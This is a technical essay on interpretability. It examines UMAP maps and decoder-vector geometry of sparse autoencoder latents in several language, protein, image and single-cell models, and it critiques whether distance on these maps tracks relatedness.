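Bricken and colleagues concluded that similar latents have small angles between their decoder vectors. The map alone can't show this, because UMAP links each latent to its nearest neighbours however far away they are. Even among 4,608 random directions in 512 dimensions, the nearest one to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.16 with it, an angle of 81 degrees. The base64 cluster therefore shows that its latents are closer to one another than to most others, but the angles have to be measured from the vectors themselves. In another appendix, Bricken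 and colleagues report that the three base64 latents have similar decoder vectors, but they don't give the cosines there.

About a tenth of the points on the first map probably mean very little, because the map includes all 4,096 latents of the larger dictionary, 460 of which are dead or very rare. Bricken and colleagues found almost none of the very rare latents interpretable and suspect that they are artefacts of training. They left them out when they compared latents by their activations.

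A decoder map can also mislead by scattering rare latents that respond to the same text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the study on another one-layer model and published a comment alongside the paper. More than half of his latents fired very rarely. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector, and 95% of them fired together on one input, but their decoder vectors differed.

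### Why the latents clump

The clumps surprised Bricken and colleagues because their earlier work on toy models had suggested that a network would space its directions out fairly evenly to limit interference. They suggest that related latents may tend to fire together or, more important in their view, may have similar effects on the output. For example, several latents that fire on full stops in different contexts might all predict a space followed by a capital letter, and similar predictions require similar neuron activations.

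The second explanation suits a one-layer model, where a latent affects the next token almost directly. In the middle of a large model, there are many later layers between a latent and the output, so two latents with similar directions may share an effect that is harder to describe.

The autoencoder may also produce some of the clumping. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", each for a different subject, such as physics or mathematics. A model could instead represent the word and the subject separately and add the two, in which case the sparsity penalty might be responsible for the many combined latents, since it is lower for one active latent than for two. The map fits either explanation, but Bricken and colleagues think the model itself uses combined representations to some extent, because a combined latent can predict physics nouns after "the" more sharply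 than the sum of two general ones.

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with randomised weights, as a control for their interpretability scores. Many of its latents fire on a single token, which suggests that an autoencoder can pick up structure from the data even when the model has learned nothing. They also trained a second transformer from a different random seed and found a median correlation of 0.72 between a latent's activations and those of its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both published maps cover only the first transformer. Maps of the other two transformers would have helped to show whether the clusters recur in a second trained model and whether they depend on training.

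### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and again as a preprint in May 2026. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, of which about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million are live. Three quarters of the live latents are in the largest dictionary, so most points in a typical combined neighbourhood probably come from it.

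The study describes three neighbourhoods in detail, each with latents from all three dictionaries, and measures closeness by the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors. Adam Pearce made the UMAPs and clustered the vectors, and his co-author Adam Jermyn chose the regions to describe. Unlike the 2023 study, this one doesn't give its UMAP settings or the number of neighbours on each map. It also doesn't specify whether the maps leave out dead latents, which matters most for the largest dictionary.

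### Around the Golden Gate Bridge

The first starting latent comes from the largest dictionary and fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, it had the highest average activation of any latent in every language that Templeton and colleagues showed.

The close neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz, the prison island in San Francisco Bay, and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, are further away. Latents for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. Anthropic's announcement of the study for general readers also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor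 Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

These neighbours are related to the bridge in different ways. Alcatraz is physically close to it, the Isle of Skye is another tourist destination, and *Vertigo* is connected mainly by its setting. Geography alone doesn't explain the order, since Solano County is much closer to the bridge than Yosemite but appears in the same middle group. "Relatedness" here means something like general association, which makes the pattern easy to recognise but hard to score.

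Neither account mentions another bridge, which is a little surprising. Latents for bridges did appear when Templeton and colleagues gave the model the words "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the latents that fired most strongly on "Bridge". The top five included one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for the word in the names of specific bridges, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A prompt finds latents that are active at the same time, which here included latents for the word itself, while the decoder neighbours are mostly places and things associated with San Francisco. Both lists show only a selection of latents, so the contrast may be smaller in the full data.

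*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, and that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had measured how well the latent's activations match its label by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of them from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well and weaker ones less so. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most.

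Both can be right. The objection implies that the bridge latent and its neighbours on the map probably overlap more than one would expect from their names. If the bridge latent fires weakly on San Francisco landmarks, finding an Alcatraz latent nearby is less surprising than it seems.

### Around immunology

The second starting latent, from the smallest dictionary, fires on immunology. A cluster at the top of its map covers people with weak immune systems, immunosuppression and diseases that impair immunity. The latents down and to the left cover specific illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then organ systems involved in immunity. Those down and to the right cover smaller-scale subjects such as immunoglobulins, then techniques such as vaccination. A cluster near the bottom, well apart from the rest, covers immunity in legal and social senses.

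Directions on the map have no meaning, because rotating or reflecting it leaves every distance, and therefore UMAP's loss, unchanged. The order of neighbouring clusters might be meaningful, for example that specific illnesses lie between immunosuppression and immune responses. Links between neighbouring latents can produce such a sequence, but so can the points' starting positions.

An immunology latent's neighbours include a cluster about legal immunity from prosecution. This may be because the two subjects share a word, or because the model represents a general idea of protection that applies to both. The map can't separate these explanations, but steering with the legal latents, or testing them on languages that use different words for the two senses, could help.

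UMAP hardly constrains the distance between groups that aren't linked, so the width of the gap also doesn't mean that legal immunity is especially unlike medical immunity.

### Around inner conflict

The third starting latent, also from the smallest dictionary, fires on inner conflicts and dilemmas. Templeton and colleagues later used this latent to get Claude to admit that it couldn't forget a word. Its neighbourhood doesn't separate cleanly into clusters, but different areas have different themes. Latents about balancing trade-offs lie near latents about opposing principles and legal conflict, and both are fairly far from latents about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

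Anthropic's announcement is less cautious. Its caption describes "clusters" for trade-offs, romantic struggles, conflicting allegiances and catch-22s, although the paper reports no clean clusters. The announcement concludes that the model's organisation of concepts matches human notions of similarity "at least somewhat", and suggests that this might explain Claude's skill with analogies. The study does not test the suggestion about analogies.

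The neighbourhood around inner conflict is weaker evidence than the one around the Golden Gate Bridge. It is easy to check whether a label like "Alcatraz" concerns San Francisco, but people can connect almost any difficult situation to inner conflict. A reader who expects a theme will therefore find one more easily among abstract labels.

### San Francisco and earthquakes

The combined maps also show how one subject appears in dictionaries of different sizes. Templeton and colleagues use San Francisco as their example of feature splitting, because its latents increase from one to two to eleven as the dictionary grows, and the new ones lie close to the original.

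The number of San Francisco latents grew about as much as the number of live latents, which is about 11 times as high in the largest dictionary as in the smallest. The increase looks modest against the total number of latents, dead ones included, which grew 32-fold. About one live latent in a million is about San Francisco in both the smallest and the largest dictionary. The share is slightly lower in the middle one, at two in 2.7 million. With counts this small the match could be luck, and the paper doesn't give its criteria for counting a latent as a San Francisco latent. Still, the match suggests that a subject can gain many points on a map simply because the dictionary grew.

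By contrast, a group of earthquake latents near the bridge latent in the middle and largest dictionaries has no counterpart in the smallest, where the nearest latents don't seem related to earthquakes. So the earthquake latents didn't come from splitting one visible in the smallest dictionary.

The smallest dictionary may still hold some information about earthquakes, because several latents can represent a subject together. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together specify New York City. A concept can also be present in the model without having a latent in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. An empty area on the map may therefore be a gap in the dictionary rather than in the model.

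### Does distance track relatedness?

Templeton and colleagues conclude that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". They also write that searching by cosine similarity consistently finds latents with related meanings or contexts.

The best argument for the maps is that their labels and positions come from different data. A latent's label comes from the text that makes it fire, and its position comes from its decoder vector. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes a related argument about such maps in general, that a UMAP of latents' vectors would be a "random mess" if the latents' descriptions held all the important structure. UMAP can make clumps out of random points, so an orderly picture is weak evidence on its own. Clumps whose members have related labels are much less likely to arise by chance.

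A rough calculation shows that chance is a poor explanation for the bridge neighbourhood, even without a formal baseline. Suppose that 15,000 of the 15.5 million live latents, about one in a thousand, concern the San Francisco area, and that the neighbourhood contains 1,000 latents, since the paper doesn't give the number. A random set of that size would contain one San Francisco latent on average, and seven or more about once in 12,000 tries. The two accounts of the neighbourhood list seven, not counting Newsom.

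But the claim about distance is stronger than this, because it implies that relatedness keeps falling as distance grows and that this holds for latents in general. The lack of a baseline or score matters much more here. The authors chose the starting latents because they were interesting, and a famous bridge is an easy case. They also knew the labels when they marked out the regions, so they could draw the boundaries around themes they recognised. They give examples that fit each distance but don't count the latents that don't fit. If a third of the latents near Alcatraz were about unrelated subjects, they could have written the same account.

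A fair test would start from a few hundred randomly chosen latents. For each one, a rater would see two others, such as its 5th and 500th nearest, in random order and without their cosine similarities, and judge which is more related to it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Templeton and colleagues encourage readers to explore other neighbourhoods in an interactive interface, where they can look for counterexamples, but these readers aren't blind to how near the latents are.

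UMAP distorts distances, but the list of latents nearest to the bridge latent doesn't depend on it, because the cosine ranking needs no projection. The ranking doesn't support everything in the three descriptions, though, and it doesn't address the choice of starting latents or the annotators' knowledge of the labels.

| Observation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Alcatraz is closer to the bridge latent than the Isle of Skye is | Cosine ranking |
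| Latents about legal immunity are among the immunology latent's neighbours | Cosine ranking |
| Legal immunity lies well apart from medical immunity | The drawing |
| Specific illnesses come between immunosuppression and immune responses | The drawing |
| Areas near the inner-conflict latent have different themes | The drawing |
| One San Francisco latent becomes two and then eleven | Cosines across dictionaries, and a reading of the labels |
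| The smallest dictionary has no earthquake latents near the bridge | A search of its nearest latents, and a reading of their labels |

The first row assumes the authors took the order from the cosines, as their phrase "distance in decoder space" implies. If they judged the order by eye from the page, it belongs with the drawing.

Cosines between pairs of neighbours could settle the rows that depend on the map. If the legal latents have cosines of about 0.4 with one another and 0.1 with the medical ones, while the medical clusters have cosines of about 0.3 with each other, the gap on the map reflects a real separation in decoder space. If all three are about 0.3, UMAP probably created the gap.

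Templeton and colleagues don't give such figures, and outsiders would struggle to interpret the cosines even if they had them, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary and Templeton and colleagues don't disclose how many dimensions its activation vectors have. With 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, the nearest of 15.5 million random directions to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.11 with it. With four times as many dimensions, the cosine would be half that.

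## Maps of other models, including maps without visible structure

Outsiders can't recompute the Claude 3 Sonnet maps, but several groups have mapped latents of models with public weights. Some of these maps show easily recognisable families of latents, while one study found only clouds without visible structure. To interpret the difference, a reader has to know which latents each map includes and which vectors the researchers gave to UMAP.

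### GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Team Steer's post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, covers every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have about 25,000 latents each, for activation vectors with 768 entries, and the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries have 16,384 latents each. Team Steer clustered the decoder directions using HDBSCAN, with a minimum sample size of 3 and a distance threshold of 0.3. They then dropped every latent labelled as noise and ran UMAP on the rest.

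These maps include only latents with close neighbours, so clumps are expected. The share of latents labelled as noise, which was high in both models, is a better guide to how common families are.

The evidence for the clusters is that their members have related meanings. One cluster at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has eight latents, for days of the week and the word "yesterday". Team Steer projected these latents onto two dimensions with principal component analysis and saw the same circular pattern that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had reported for weekdays. That study linked each of 65,536 decoder directions for Mistral 7B to its closest neighbours, which produced roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. The researchers were looking for groups of latents that jointly represent something no single direction can, and found no obvious examples besides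 the circles for weekdays and months. Team Steer looked for time-related clusters because of this result, so its weekday cluster was not a blind discovery, but two clustering methods did find weekdays in two different models.

The latents in other clusters share a word more than a meaning. Five latents at layer 5 respond to "side" in different uses, and another cluster covers "points" as percentages, scores or directions. The cluster of compass words comes from the input to the first layer, where the model has not yet processed any context, so its latents can reflect only the words themselves. Neighbouring latents on such a map may therefore be related by word in one place and by subject in another.

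Team Steer also noticed that maps of nearby layers look alike, for example layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small and layers 11 to 14 of Gemma. They judged this by eye, and each layer has its own separately trained dictionary. Separate UMAP runs have no shared axes, so a latent's position on one map doesn't show where to look on another. The same difficulty arises in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, which maps unit-length decoder vectors for models trained on different data and compares the layouts. The study describes UMAP's role as exploratory and qualitative, which seems right given this difficulty.

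*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) plots latents from two autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small on one map. One autoencoder was trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, and the other mainly to preserve the model's final output. Their latents overlap over much of the map, but some regions hold latents almost entirely from one autoencoder. The researchers described seven regions by hand. One, with many latents that fire only late in a long text, contains 91 latents from the first autoencoder and 18 from the second. This suggests that the second has fewer latents for position in the text, but the researchers caution that more of them could lie elsewhere on the map.

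### A protein model with outside labels

A protein language model processes protein sequences, with amino acids as its tokens. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of a small one, ESM-2-8M, whose activation vectors have 320 entries. They give the dictionary size as 10,420 latents per layer (32 times 320 would be 10,240). They made a UMAP of the latents and grouped them by their decoder vectors.

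They could check the groups against Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations of proteins' parts and functions. One cluster contains latents that fire on slightly different parts of the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three latents in another cluster all match a barrel-shaped receptor found in bacterial membranes. One of them fires almost exclusively on that receptor, with an F1 score of 0.998, where F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases the latent finds. The other two also fire on other barrel-shaped proteins, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611. So a specific latent lies close to more general ones, much as one would expect from feature splitting, but here within a single dictionary.

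This is stronger evidence than a language model's label, because the annotations existed before the autoencoder did. But it covers only part of the map. Fewer than 20% of the latents have Swiss-Prot labels, and Simon and Zou picked the clusters to describe. They recognised that one cluster with no Swiss-Prot labels concerns glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars, by looking at the proteins that activate it.

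### Curve detectors in an image model

Researchers have studied the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron, sorting the neurons into families such as curve detectors. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors than researchers had found by examining neurons alone. Her later study mapped the layer mixed3b with two kinds of dictionary.

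In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, Gorton found meaningful structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but no obvious boundaries between families. A plausible reason is that curves come in every orientation, so detectors for similar orientations should have similar directions and the family should spread out along a smooth path. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues more generally that no single autoencoder latent covers a whole curved shape in activation space, but a group of latents together can trace it.

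The second dictionary was a group crosscoder, which has image symmetry built in. Gorton made 32 versions of each image, from 16 rotations and their mirror images, and recorded the activations at the matching point in each version. The encoder receives the activations for the original image only, but the decoder has to reconstruct all 32 sets. Each latent's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per version, and rotating the image corresponds to reordering the blocks. To compare latents $i$ and $j$, she tried every transformation $g$ and kept the best match:

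$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos\left(\mathbf{f}_i,\ g(\mathbf{f}_j)\right)$$

Two latents for the same curve at different angles count as nearly identical under this measure. The resulting map has distinct clusters that largely match the families from the earlier neuron research, including one for corners and small dents that ranges from sharp to rounded shapes.

Gorton concludes that group crosscoders separate families more clearly, but the two maps differ in distance measure as well as dictionary. She used $S_{ij}$ for the crosscoder's first UMAP step and plain cosine for the ordinary autoencoder, so orientation pushed latents apart on only one of the maps. A crosscoder map drawn with plain cosine would show how much of the improvement comes from training. She judged both maps by eye and did not report the size of either dictionary.

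### Maps of labels and maps with unstated inputs

Researchers can also map latents by the text of their labels, as Marcílio-Jr and Eler did for SmolLM2. The result looks much like a map of decoder directions, with clusters for topics such as programming and medicine.

On a label map, latents lie together because their labels are similar, so a clump of similar labels is not evidence about the model's activation space.

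Team Steer's cooking cluster groups vaguely labelled latents with baking latents, but a label map would place the vaguely labelled ones on other islands.

*ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for finding latents that match a concept, probably draws a label map, which places latents by embeddings of their explanations. It runs UMAP on vectors with 3,072 entries, using cosine distance, 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.3, and groups the latents into 10, 30 or 90 clusters. The evidence for a label map is that the tool finds suitable dictionaries by matching a user's query with the latents' explanations, and that one of OpenAI's text-embedding models also outputs vectors with 3,072 entries. Some language models have activation vectors of that length too, so the length alone is not conclusive.

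In the Google explainer *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) show a UMAP of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, with cluster names written by a language model. They point out that many of the latents concern programming, which probably reflects the training data. They don't specify whether they embedded the latents' decoder directions or their labels. If they embedded labels, the size of the programming area depends on how often the labelling model used programming terms.

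Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) is the largest of these maps. Its interactive display has clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, the sounds and spelling of words, and patterns in names, such as placeholders and citations. Goodfire hadn't yet tested whether the latents within the behaviour-related cluster have distinct effects. The post gives no UMAP settings and places the autoencoder at "an intermediate layer" of the model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) describes what is probably the same autoencoder, at layer 50 with an average of 121 active latents per token. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, latent numbers for this dictionary reach at least 65,373, which would fit a total of 65,536, or eight per dimension of the model's activations.

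Goodfire never specifies which vectors went into UMAP, but its explanation for some outliers gives a clue. Latents for special formatting tokens and for repeated chat text, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, sit alone or in small groups away from the main mass. Goodfire suggests that special tokens often have very large activations, so their latents might also have a large magnitude and lie far from other points. This makes sense only if the vectors are in activation space and their length affects distance, so it doesn't fit embedded labels or decoder directions scaled to length 1.

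The map is therefore probably one of unscaled decoder vectors, but the clue is weak. Goodfire offers the remark as one of two possible explanations; the other is that the model has memorised text it has encountered so often. Labels about formatting tokens would also form an island on a label map, because they resemble one another and little else. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, its earlier work on a smaller Llama model, Goodfire searched for nearest neighbours among embedded labels, but to test the labels rather than to draw a map.

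The magnitude explanation also has a problem, because Goodfire's training recipe starts from Anthropic's April 2024 version, in which the sparsity penalty includes the decoder vector's length, so a strongly active latent doesn't need a long decoder vector. The autoencoder is public, so anyone can test the explanation by scaling the decoder vectors to length 1 and redrawing the map. If the formatting latents rejoin the main mass, their isolation came from vector length.

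### Single-cell models: an empty map and a structured one

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, reports the clearest negative result. He studied Geneformer and scGPT, which treat genes as tokens and were each trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. He trained a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ on each layer, using 4,608 latents for Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions and 2,048 for scGPT's 512. He then ran UMAP on the decoder vectors with cosine distance, and every projection was a "structureless" cloud.

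Latents can be interpretable and have specific effects even when a map of their directions shows no visible structure. About half of Geneformer's latents match at least one entry in databases of gene functions. Kendiukhov also set 50 well-annotated latents at layer 11 to zero, one at a time. For the median latent, the model's output changed 2.36 times as much at the genes in the latent's annotation as at other genes.

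Kendiukhov attributes the empty map to decoder vectors that are almost perpendicular "by design", citing a mean pairwise cosine of 0.0007. But the training loss contains only the reconstruction error, and nothing in it rewards perpendicular directions. The mean is also a poor test for clusters, because positive and negative cosines cancel and close neighbours are a tiny share of all pairs. Suppose Geneformer's 4,608 latents formed 768 tight families of six, with cosines of 0.5 inside each family and none on average between families. Each latent would have 5 relatives among 4,607 others, and the mean cosine would be

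$$\frac{5}{4607} \times 0.5 \approx 0.0005$$

A dictionary made up entirely of families could thus have a mean as low as the one he reports.

He also compared latents within and between "modules", groups of latents that tend to fire together. Cosines within modules were higher by only 0.075 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). But each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, so each module has several hundred members, and the same families of six would raise the average within a module by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Small families could therefore be present and hardly affect this measure.

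The mean absolute cosine, in which positive and negative values don't cancel, shows that the directions aren't spread evenly. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, it is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.

| Model | Mean absolute cosine expected by chance | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer ($d$ = 1,152) | 0.024 | 0.033–0.040 |
| scGPT ($d$ = 512) | 0.035 | 0.038–0.049 |

Geneformer's values match what random directions would give in roughly 400 to 580 dimensions, rather than 1,152. This difference could come from clusters, or from decoder vectors that have larger components in some dimensions than in others without forming groups.

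The map is better evidence against families than the averages are, because UMAP should pull tight families of six into small clumps. But hundreds of tiny clumps might still look like an even cloud at ordinary size, and the paper describes the decoder maps without printing one. The cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour would help settle the question. It should be about 0.11 by chance for Geneformer, but Kendiukhov doesn't report the measured value.

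He then drew maps from other data, and these do show structure. For one map, he represented each latent at layer 11 by its database terms, giving more weight to rarer terms, and ran UMAP with cosine distance, 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.1. Annotated latents formed one group and unannotated latents another, but this split is automatic because the 2,025 latents without terms all have the same empty vector. The finer groups among the 2,583 annotated latents, which he drew with t-SNE, another projection method, are more informative and partly match the modules.

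Kendiukhov calls this match independent validation, but the annotations and the modules both depend on what makes the latents fire. He derived the annotations from the 20 genes that activate each latent most strongly, and the modules from latents that fire on the same genes. His third kind of map draws the modules as a network, with each module in its own region. These separate regions were bound to appear because he kept only the links inside modules.

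### Possible reasons for the difference

The decoder maps with known dictionary sizes differ in many ways at once:

| Model | Latents | Latents per dimension | Latents drawn | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | About 25,000 | About 32 | At most 35% | Weekdays, cooking, compass words |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7 | Under 10% | Clusters that look alike in nearby layers |
| ESM-2-8M | 10,420 | About 32 | Not stated | Kinase sites, barrel-shaped receptors |
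| Geneformer | 4,608 | 4 | Not stated | No structure |
| scGPT | 2,048 | 4 | Not stated | No structure |

The two maps without visible structure come from the dictionaries with the fewest latents per dimension, which fits the idea that feature splitting should give a larger dictionary more families. None of these studies tested this by varying dictionary size within the same model. Kendiukhov acknowledges that four latents per dimension with 32 active is only one of many possible designs. A direct test would be to train a Geneformer dictionary with 36,864 latents, or 32 per dimension, and map it the same way.

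The protein result counts against the idea that biological models lack families of similar directions. It doesn't rule out a cause particular to single-cell data, where the order of genes carries less information than the order of words or amino acids. Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer dictionaries on a single line of leukaemia cells, which might have limited the variety of latents. But he used immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT and reports no better map for that model.

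The choice of latents explains part of the contrast with the language models. Team Steer discarded the isolated latents before drawing, while Kendiukhov mentions no such filter. A map of all 16,384 Gemma latents would consist mostly of points that HDBSCAN called noise, and might look as empty as Geneformer's. A fair comparison would require running HDBSCAN on the Geneformer directions with Team Steer's settings and measuring the share that falls into clusters. Anthropic's detailed neighbourhoods are even more selective, because the researchers chose each starting latent for being interesting.

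The UMAP settings could also matter. Kendiukhov gives the number of neighbours and min_dist for his annotation map but not for the decoder maps. If he used UMAP's default min_dist for the decoder maps, small families would be harder to see than on Anthropic's 20,992-point map, which packs linked points much more tightly.

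## Measurements of decoder-space structure without a projection

The islands on Team Steer's maps and the empty clouds on Kendiukhov's could both be partly due to UMAP, which can split, merge or hide groups. Measuring decoder directions in the full space avoids this problem. Researchers have done this at several scales, from halves of a dictionary down to single pairs of latents, and found different amounts of structure at each.

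### Lobes of latents that fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and first grouped the latents without using the decoder.

They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model in blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. A latent counted as firing in a block if its activation exceeded 1 at any token. Two latents co-occurred when both fired in the same block, even at different tokens, so the groups reflect kinds of document more than particular words.

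Li and colleagues tried five scores for the strength of co-occurrence. The best match with decoder geometry came from the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does, then

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

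Three invented pairs of latents, each observed over 200,000 blocks, suggest why the choice of measure matters. The overlap coefficient is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, divided by the number in which the rarer one fires. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which both fire or neither does.

| Pair | Blocks in which each fires | Shared blocks | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
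|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 2,000 and 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated, both rare | 2,000 and 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Unrelated, one common | 100,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Both unrelated pairs share exactly as many blocks as expected by chance, so phi is zero for both. But the overlap coefficient is higher for the last pair than for the related pair.

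Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as link strengths and cuts the network into a chosen number of pieces while avoiding cuts to strong links. They call the pieces lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, the network split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose half divided into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers. To check these descriptions, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block. In code and mathematics documents, this was disproportionately often the code and mathematics lobe.

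Li and colleagues compared the lobes with decoder space in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again, using only the cosines between decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Second, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

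As a random baseline for the first test, they shuffled the labels of the cosine-based clusters. For the second, they replaced every decoder direction with a random one and retrained the classifier. This was a sensible precaution because a classifier with 2,304 inputs can fit a lot of noise. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines, respectively.

With so many latents, though, even a loose match can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. If both methods had split 16,384 latents into equal halves, shuffled labels would give an adjusted mutual information with a standard deviation of only about 0.00006, so a result 954 standard deviations above chance would be a score of about 0.06. Two groupings reach that score when they agree on 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance. For ten equal lobes, the corresponding score would be about 0.16. The lobes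 are therefore certainly not due to chance, but the borders between them in decoder space could still be very blurred.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently even when reconstruction is exact, so the agreement was not guaranteed. However, the agreement may not come from anything the transformer learned. Code and prose use different tokens, so a dictionary trained on a transformer with random weights might also have lobes, and neither baseline rules this out.

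A whole-dictionary map of these latents can therefore fairly show a code side and a prose side, but the exact boundary between them deserves little weight.

### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues also asked whether the decoder directions form a round cloud, as random directions would. They computed the directions' covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction, and fitted a power law to the hundred largest eigenvalues. At layer 12 the $k$-th largest is roughly proportional to $k^{-0.47}$, so the first fitted eigenvalue is almost nine times the hundredth. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the first would be only about 1.1 times the hundredth. The eigenvalues fall off more slowly near the ends of the model, with exponents of −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24, which give a ratio of about three.

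Li and colleagues describe the shape as a "fractal cucumber", long in some directions and progressively thinner in others. This shape makes the simple chance level for cosines too low for this dictionary. It also means that no two-dimensional linear projection captures much of the cloud's variance. If the eigenvalues follow the fitted line, the two longest directions hold about 8% of the variance in the top hundred, and less of the total. A plot on the first two principal components would then discard more than nine tenths of the variance, which is one reason mapmakers use UMAP despite its distortions.

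A stretched cloud need not contain clumps, so Li and colleagues measured clumping separately. They estimated the cloud's entropy from the distance between each point and its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and compared it with the entropy of a smooth Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Points in a clump have closer neighbours, which lowers the entropy. Li and colleagues report strong clustering, particularly in the middle layers.

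This result is much less reliable than the one about lobes. The paper defines its clustering measure as how far the entropy falls below the Gaussian's, so more clumping should raise it, yet the paper reports that the measure is lower in the middle layers. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also gives the logarithms of the eigenvalues twice their proper weight. If the code has the same error, the trend across layers could simply reflect the shape of the cloud.

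### Blocks in the weight matrix

Latents might also divide into groups that use separate parts of the activation space. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for such a division in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. If it exists, some rotation of the space would leave one group of latents with non-zero entries only in, say, the first 192 of 768 coordinates, and the other group only in the rest. Sorting the latents by group would then arrange the rotated weight matrix into two rectangular blocks, with zeros elsewhere.

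The right rotation is unknown, but finding it is unnecessary because rotating the space changes only $V$ in the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. Any blocks must therefore also appear in $U$, whose rows correspond to latents. Gao and colleagues sorted the rows of $U$ to put latents with similar profiles next to one another, and found two fuzzy blocks. About 25% of the latents lie mostly in a subspace with 25% of the dimensions, and the other 75% lie mostly in the remaining dimensions.

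The latents in the smaller block fire on less varied tokens. To measure variety, Gao and colleagues computed an effective number of tokens,

$$m = \exp\left(-\sum_v p_v \log p_v\right)$$

where $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the latent's average squared activation. A latent that fires equally on 50 different tokens has $m = 50$. Every latent in the smaller block had a value under 100, while some in the larger block reached 1,000. The division seems to be between latents tied to particular words and latents that fire on broader contexts.

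There are two reasons not to expect this division on a decoder map. Gao and colleagues used the encoder vectors, and a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in quite different directions. They also left the vectors at their original lengths. The smaller block has longer encoder vectors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could have guided the decomposition towards the split. (They sorted the rows with a one-dimensional UMAP, but sorting can't create blocks because it leaves the values in each row unchanged.)

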